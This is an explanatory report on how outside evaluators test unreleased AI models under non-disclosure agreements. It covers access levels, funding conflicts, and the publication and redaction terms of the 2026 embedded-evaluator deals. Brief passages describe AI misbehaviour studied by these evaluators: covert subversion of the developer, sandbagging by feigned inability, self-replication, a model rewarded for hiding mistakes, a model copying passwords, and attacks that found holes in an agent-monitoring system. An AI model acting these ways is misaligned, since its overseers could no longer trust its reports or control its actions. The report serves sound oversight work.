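# Independent external testing of AI models under non-disclosure restrictions

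## What a non-disclosure agreement restricts and what makes a test independent

Companies that develop large AI models often ask outsiders to test the models before release. The outsiders look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. An external evaluator is any person or organisation outside the developer that does this work or examines the developer's safety practices. Before seeing an unreleased model, the evaluator usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids its signatories from revealing specified information without the other side's consent. The model is then confidential, meaning that some or all of the facts about it are known only to the developer and the people it admits.

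In principle, a small group can test such a model properly. Secrecy about a model does not by itself prevent a sound test, but it can prevent anyone else from knowing that the test was sound. A team may have all the access it needs, work carefully and reach the right conclusion, but a reader who sees only the developer's one-paragraph summary still cannot tell that team from a careless one.

### Five things a developer may keep secret

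Suppose a developer hires three specialists to test whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network without human help. The developer can keep five things secret, and each secret hinders a different part of the specialists' work.

If the model's existence is secret, the test itself may still go well, but the specialists cannot ask a colleague about an odd result, and if the model is never released, nobody will learn that a test took place. Secrecy about behaviour affects the written report, because the specialists can watch the model work but cannot publish the transcripts, so readers cannot judge whether an attack scored as a failure nearly succeeded. Secrecy about the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) damages the test directly. Without the weights or a suitable substitute, the specialists cannot retrain a model that refuses to attack anything, and may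 mistake a refusal for an inability. Secrecy about training data and methods leaves them unsure what a score means, because the model may have seen the test problems and their answers during training. If the results are secret, the three specialists cannot share them with the public, while the developer remains free to quote whichever figure it likes.

A developer may withhold weights and training data from testers. An NDA instead restricts what testers can tell others, and it often lets them see more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign NDAs so that OpenAI can share non-public information with them.

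The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with that statement define "Confidential Information" to include unreleased models, their outputs, anything the tester creates or discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. The tester's own findings are therefore confidential. A "Non-Public Model" is any model, including any version or snapshot, that OpenAI has not released to the public by the tester's proposed publication date. On a plain reading, a result from an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) stays confidential even after a later version of the same model is released, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise in writing.

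### Why developers want secrecy

The most obvious reason for these restrictions is commercial. Model weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable AI systems, accepts that deeper access could expose weights, proprietary training data and security documents to leaks, theft or sabotage. It also notes that privacy law limits who may see some datasets and that export controls may exclude some foreign nationals. Another concern is that an evaluator working for several rivals may pass on what it learns at one company to the next. A developer may also want to keep an unannounced model secret until launch, and can fairly object that faults in an early version may be gone by the time the model is sold.

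Outside evaluators share one of the developers' reasons for withholding information, the fear of misuse. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the evaluation itself. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, removed complete transcripts of its AI agents at work and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses from a 2023 report. The concern had some basis, because Auto-GPT's creator had said that a published description of METR's tests inspired his tool, an early one for making language models carry out tasks on their own.

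These are good reasons, but some justify more secrecy than others. They justify keeping model weights off outsiders' computers and leaving instructions for attacks unpublished. It is harder to see how any of them would justify hiding, once the model is on sale, that a test took place, or that the testers thought the safeguards inadequate and the developer has since repaired them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is a sensible security rule, but where outside testing is voluntary, the developer decides what is necessary.

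### Evaluations, reviews and audits

People use "evaluation", "review" and "audit" loosely, and a reader who confuses them will overestimate what some tests can show. An evaluation measures something, such as what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In a review, the reviewers check whether the developer's own evidence supports its conclusion, and they may never use the model.

OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to release publicly. It was concerned that a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. Because it judged that few outside testers had the infrastructure to attempt such retraining on a large scale, OpenAI did the retraining itself, showed its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks, and recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The review checked OpenAI's reasoning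 more strongly than its execution because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, by a party entitled to report a failure. An evaluator can finish with a number, whereas an auditor has to say whether the developer met the criteria. Brundage and colleagues put the weight elsewhere, on a qualified party that examines an organisation systematically in order to give others assurance, and the labels remain unsettled in practice. METR lists its examinations of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models as "reviews". Brundage and colleagues count the first of them among the earliest audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models.)

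What external testing can establish depends on the testers' access to the model. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access extends to the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches these levels to techniques. Standard test sets and hand-written attacks need only black-box access. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the study of a model's internal mechanisms need white-box access, or a remote arrangement that lets testers run the same operations without being able to copy the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to source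 code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results, all of which a team could lack even if it had the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the actual system and show how it would behave in practice. That seems right, but only if the system tested is the one that ships, and only for the inputs that someone thought to try. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

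### Five controls

An external tester may still depend on the developer. A test's independence depends on who chooses the testers, who pays them, who sets the questions, who controls the evidence, and who decides on publication. A developer can give up some of these controls and keep the rest, so independence is a matter of degree.

A developer that picks its own testers can pick lenient ones, and testers who know this have a reason to be lenient. Payment has a similar effect. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and states that payment never depends on results. Brundage and colleagues regard such a rule as important but insufficient, since an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Declining payment does not remove the concern about access, because unpaid assessors also need the developer's permission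 to test again.

Whoever designs a test can leave out questions that might produce unwelcome results. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. In the case of the three specialists, a developer that tests only whether its model can break into a network unaided will not learn how much faster the model makes a human intruder.

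Control of the evidence includes which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, which safeguards are switched off, and whether the developer can watch. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence, so that it cannot prepare its next model for the same questions.

OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and, it says, to ensure factual accuracy. Substantial reports have passed this review, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on the model o1 by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. However, readers cannot tell from the published reports whether the review has blocked others, so a run of reassuring reports could mean that the models are good or that unfavorable findings were withheld. Under this arrangement, even if an evaluator chose its own questions,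 refused payment and had full access, the public would learn its findings only with the company's consent.

### From the 2023 pilots to embedded evaluators

Early testers worked with very few of these controls. In 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR's public account of the work is dated 17 March 2023. The team considered a model dangerous if it could plausibly replicate itself, meaning that it could earn or obtain money, rent a server and run a copy of itself there, assuming no human tried to stop it.

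In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes said the team she led put most of its effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. The testers set a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server, and watched where the model failed. They then gave it a tool that might help and tried again. They had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as the web browser and followed the model's commands.

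At that time the team could not fine-tune the model, which mattered because developers train models to refuse some tasks, or to claim that they cannot do them, whether or not they can. To compensate, a person sometimes chose the most promising of several options the model produced. A person also sometimes corrected a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed or whether a deeper failure of reasoning remained. This method relied on the testers' guess about which mistakes fine-tuning would fix. They found no way to make the models much better at these tasks. In GPT-4's system card, its report on tests of the model, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers had not had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It also acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests of that version with the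 testers' own fine-tuning.

METR did all this work under an NDA. Some people mistook the work for an audit, and Barnes later published a clarification saying that METR's top priority was to develop the science of evaluations and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. The companies were not formally expected to consider the findings when deciding whether to release the models, and METR had less access than a proper evaluation needed.

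The NDA was only part of the problem. Financial auditors routinely read confidential books, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as proof that outsiders can handle very sensitive information and still serve the public. But a financial auditor also issues an opinion that others can rely on. METR had agreed to confidentiality without gaining the right to issue such an opinion.

Developers gave outside testers little further access for about a year. METR appears to have had no special access to new models after the first half of 2023. As of 2024, there was only one publicly known recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator of dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind gave the UK's AI Safety Institute access, which was minimal by the available accounts. Google also let several outside groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the option of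 turning off its safety filters. Secrecy may not fully explain the limited access, since Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff.

Government institutes then took up some of the work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes of a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and the public could rarely see evaluators' contracts. In 2026 embedded evaluators began working inside developers, with access to internal systems and staff. They included six METR researchers at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

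## Choosing and vetting the testers

A developer that wants outsiders to test a confidential model needs people who are competent, can keep secrets and have no stake in the result. Few people meet all three requirements, because most experts learned the work at AI companies or alongside people who still work there. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that anyone with the right expertise has probably come into contact with the people they would assess. Testers with no ties at all may not exist, so a more realistic aim is to know each tester's ties and avoid a group whose members all share the same ones.

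### Who could do the work

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, have the most experience with unreleased models. Philanthropy largely funds them, so they can survive being shut out by a developer, but they lose access to the models they most want to study. METR could still test public models, but it would know no more about the next unreleased one than any other customer. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved no company.

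Commercial firms have larger staffs and long experience of keeping clients' secrets, but when a client leaves, they lose its fees and sometimes other business too. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, so an unwelcome finding by Faculty could hurt sales that its parent company hopes to make. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

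Government institutes can use classified information, which helps them judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work. Because taxpayers fund them, a dispute with a developer should not threaten their budgets. But where testing is voluntary, a developer can withdraw their access as it can any other tester's, and they answer to ministers who may want the domestic AI industry to prosper.

University researchers are often good judges of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and developers do not usually pay their salaries. An NDA harms them more than it harms a consultant, because their careers depend on publishing. They can avoid the NDA by testing public models without permission, but then they have little legal protection. Speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted them to have more, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party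 Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

Rival developers probably know the most about how AI models work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, but those models were already public. A rival that tests a secret model can profit from anything it learns about the model's weaknesses or how the developer built it. Two rivals that test each other also have a reason to be lenient. It seems safer to ask a rival's staff to criticise the test plan without showing them the model.

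The three specialists testing whether a model can break into a company's network might sensibly be a security consultant who breaks into networks for a living, a nonprofit evaluator experienced in elicitation, and an academic who studies measurement. All three have something to lose, but no single threat from the developer would worry them equally.

### Who pays them

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Philanthropists fund its work instead. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of one collaborative grant at about $17 million, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

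Developers still give METR valuable free use of their models. In one report, METR disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of the sums involved. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, as METR (2026) reported. METR missed the theft partly because the credits were free and partly because its own tests routinely use large volumes.

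Apollo Research has taken some money that traces back to the industry. It was one of 11 recipients of more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grant was for building tools to detect scheming by AI agents, so it did not pay for an assessment of any particular model. The grant does not show whether Apollo also charges developers for its tests.

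Some proposals would make evaluators less dependent on a single developer. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for frontier companies to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. A shared fund would stop a single company from punishing its own assessor, but it would give less protection to an assessor whose findings embarrass the whole industry. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* favours nonprofit auditors with no company representatives on their boards, funded by a mix of companies, governments and outside donors so that they could do without any single funder.

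Philanthropic funding can also tie evaluators to AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced links between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund and the evaluators those charities support. He asks how the public would feel if oil companies were linked to environmental inspectors in the same way. His map shows no case in which a donor changed a finding, but his argument doesn't require one because it concerns whether outsiders have reason to trust the result. He takes his test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. METR is badly placed to make that judgment about its own donors.

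### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

A contract can hide who funded a test, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see many of the problems and solutions. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding or its access until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved at most about 2 per cent.

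Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at the time of the o3 announcement. The support became controversial in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check results independently.

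None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was wrong. But the mathematicians had lost the chance to decline, and early readers had assumed the test was independent without knowing that one of the companies it would rank had paid for it. To avoid Epoch's mistake, a small group can agree to keep the model secret but refuse to sign any term that would stop it, once a result is published, from naming its funder or saying what the developer had seen of the test.

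### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, covers such ties in its written standard, AEF-1. The standard bars a developer from exercising organisational or financial control over its evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators who adopt it publish their answers to a checklist. The Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, their pay should not depend on their findings, and they should have no other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture seems not to meet the last condition.

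SecureBio has already used the checklist to disclose facts that a developer might have preferred to leave vague. OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before release, although AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four business days.

The questions about personal ties are weaker. One is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the company last month, or who is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. His example is a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have volunteered more than the question required. By comparison, the journal PNAS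 asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but Bak-Coleman finds that it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. This matters because OpenAI named the company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

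Most of these gaps would be easy to close by also asking about recent jobs and consulting, ongoing talks about new jobs, close relatives, and money from competitors. It is better to ask before the contract is signed. A medical guideline panel can let a member with a conflict join the discussion without voting, but a testing team of three that loses a member halfway through may be unable to finish. These questions cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. That would protect the evaluator's salaries, but the developer could still invite someone else next time.

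### Keeping secrets inside an evaluator

The developer also needs to vet the testers, since it must trust them not to leak. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, from public facts to secrets it keeps from most of its staff. An unreleased model's capabilities, its developer and the timing of the tests are at the most restricted end, and only the researchers directly involved may know them. Those researchers give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when both people in a conversation know the real name. Nobody else at METR can run the model or read its output, and the team works on a secret copy of METR's software.

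Much of the policy deals with ordinary carelessness. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. METR warns them about meeting titles that appear on room-booking screens, and about betting in public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside information. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a few denials would reveal by elimination which one it has. The technical rules are more conventional. Staff log in through a central system, mostly from approved devices. METR's computers run only approved programs, and automatic monitoring checks for signs of a break-in.

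These precautions limit what the best-informed people can say in public. When METR's staff comment on AI companies, they may use only public information, and outside official statements they are supposed to avoid sweeping remarks about what no laboratory can yet do. The policy covers funding as well as models, and after FrontierMath there is a good case for treating any payment from a developer as public.

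Even careful rules can fail. In March 2026, thieves stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server, where a faulty program had silently switched off the login check. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished data, which included some sensitive model output that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR saw no sign that attackers had used it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. A team of three could hardly build such protections for a single job. It would do better to use an established evaluator's systems, or the developer's if the developer agrees not to monitor the team's work.

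### What developers asked for in October 2026

Some developers wanted more protection than an evaluator's own rules provide. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. A person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

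An observer might stop someone from copying a file, but would also see which questions the testers ask and which answers alarm them. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them blamed the way they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed their account. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Checking what evaluators take out of the building would protect most trade secrets with less intrusion.

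The bar on working at two laboratories would restrict evaluators more if it applied to whole organisations rather than only to individuals. If it applies only to individuals, an evaluator can send different people to each developer and keep them apart, much as METR already does internally. If it applies to the organisation, the evaluator depends on one developer for access and cannot compare developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, researchers had access to internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. An evaluator that had seen only one of these companies could not easily tell whether that company's practices were unusually poor or normal for the industry.

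Anthropic also gives newer partners less access until they have earned its trust. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio began at the lowest of three access levels, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Getting to know an evaluator before opening internal systems to it is reasonable, but an evaluator hoping for more access has an obvious reason to go easy on the company.

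### How much a few people can cover

After Anthropic let in six METR researchers, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with the same access as employees would also face the same paperwork while trying to design their own tests, and they would leave some of it unread.

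Krell is right about a laboratory as a whole, but testing a narrower claim takes fewer people. A single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Two people, one of them from Redwood Research, later did the same kind of work at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the dangers of automating AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). The reviewers thought that a survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Their finding is also some evidence against the worry that METR's dependence on access makes it timid.

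In all three cases the testers found a fault, which a few people can do because one working attack proves that a system is vulnerable, however many documents they never opened. To conclude that a system has no serious weakness, they would have to know how much they had missed, and Krell's objection is hard to answer on that point. The three specialists could properly report how often one version of the model broke into particular networks in a fixed number of attempts, but not that the model is safe to release, and they should turn down a contract that asks them to report that it is.

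## Agreeing on what may be published

Testers should settle what they may publish before they start, because once they have found something embarrassing, the developer has no reason to loosen the terms. Testing contracts used to be almost entirely private. But in October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with several outside evaluators, and enough of the terms became public to show how the important clauses work.

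### The clauses

The scope clause sets which questions, models and period the testers may examine. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI and covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

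A tight scope lets a small team finish, but a serious discovery can fall outside it. Suppose the three specialists testing whether a model can break into a company's network notice that it has also copied passwords from the developer's own systems. On a strict reading of their contract, they may have no right to mention the passwords. They could ask for terms that let them report any serious hazard they find and list the questions they were unable to answer. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement that its reports will include such a list.

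How much testers can say also depends on what the contract counts as confidential. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 counted anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential. Under a definition that broad, a developer with the right to remove "confidential information" could cut almost every line of a report. A better contract would list the confidential items, such as weights, source code and customer records, and expressly exclude the testers' conclusions.

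An approval right lets the developer stop the report, and it may be able to do so just by leaving a request for approval unanswered. Some contracts come close to creating this right without naming it. Reuters saw one whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under a definition of confidential information like OpenAI's, that would include the findings themselves.

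Under a redaction right, the report still appears, but with some information removed, and the permitted grounds determine how much. Anthropic can request removals from METR's reports only in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* introduces a similar list with "such as", so there may be other categories. METR is not supposed to see any of this material, so the clause should mostly apply to what METR receives by accident.

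OpenAI has wider grounds for requesting removals. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders can't verify that OpenAI keeps this promise, because it depends on the company's motive, and nearly every bad result about an unreleased model contains some detail that the company could honestly call confidential. A list of categories is easier to enforce, because an arbitrator could compare a removed passage with the list without guessing why the company wanted it removed.

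Testers also need permission to say that the developer removed something. In its 2026 report on AI agents inside four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That reassures readers only if METR was free to write the opposite. A right to dispute removals goes further because it lets testers say they think a removal was unjustified, without revealing the missing text.

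Interviews with staff raise a different problem. An engineer who tells the specialists that the monitoring system was off for a week in June may have misremembered. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's evidence, METR drew on interviews with key employees, written answers and internal documents, and tried to indicate where this non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

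This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's careless remark, and a fact the company has formally confirmed is more credible than a casual comment. But to request an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI at least roughly what it heard. Since OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, it could often work out who had spoken. Staff may already be wary. CNBC reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the dismissed employees' account.

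A developer that cannot block a report may still be able to delay it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If the developer takes two months to choose its redactions, customers will have used the model for weeks before they can read about its faults. The reported terms of the 2026 agreements include no deadline in days. The specialists could ask for the right to publish if the developer has not named its redactions within, say, fifteen working days.

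The reported terms also do not cover early termination by either side. A duty of confidentiality can outlast the work, so a developer could see a bad interim result, end the project and leave the testers bound to secrecy with no report to publish. A fair termination clause would let the testers publish what they had found by then and state who had ended the work. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on tests and internal use, which might give it some protection if the first comes out before the second stage ends.

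### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI and promised to let outside evaluators into his company whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

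Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. Besides the safeguards on ownership and pay described earlier, they asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

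On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Two people with knowledge of the talks said that on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's essay, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control.

Neither company fully denied the Reuters report. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose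 whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it reserves a right to approve new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI could still exert a great deal of control through the redactions it described.

Another source, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. A plausible example is a record of what a model was rewarded for in training, which might help a rival copy the method but might also show that the model was rewarded for hiding its mistakes. The developer and the testers could disagree in good faith about publishing such a record.

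Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October, five days before the article appeared, so its publication cannot explain the change. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. METR did better than this suggests. It may have helped that METR had its own money and that Amodei had named it in his essay as an example of the evaluators he wanted. Few other evaluators had either.

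### The terms they reached

Reuters described Anthropic's three tiers of agreement on 15 October. METR's is in the highest tier and SecureBio's is in the lowest. OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and Apollo published the most detailed terms.

| Agreement | Access | Approval before publication | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about removals |
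|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Required | Potentially everything, by refusing approval | No right reported |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | Not required | Some information; grounds not reported | May challenge removals publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | Not required | Narrow categories, such as customer data | May explain and publicly challenge removals without revealing the text |
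| OpenAI (Apollo) | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff selected by OpenAI | No approval right reported; OpenAI reviews for redactions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | May explain how removals affect its conclusions, and say when OpenAI declines an attestation |

The widest gap in publication rights is between two external evaluators of the same company, Anthropic. Anthropic has a reason to be careful with newcomers, who may misread what they see, but it could correct their mistakes by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without the power to stop a report. SecureBio also had some experience with Anthropic's work, since it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

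Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly close to METR's. Apollo can tell readers that a removal has weakened the support for a conclusion, which may be the most useful thing for them to know. But the reported terms don't expressly give Apollo the right to say that OpenAI was wrong to ask for the removal.

Of OpenAI's other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are good enough. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

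OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept credits for computing or model use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI also said that its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will see full reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. The committee sits above the company's management but is part of the same organisation, and the reported terms don't oblige it to tell the public if it thinks material was wrongly removed from a report.

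### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers thought these agreements fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because staff can show evaluators what they have missed. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which must deter some of the people with the most to report.

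Tomek Korbak, another employee OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators earlier in the year. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

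OpenAI says each assessor gets what its evaluation needs. The company lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible researchers, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI told NPR, whose story WXPR carried, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

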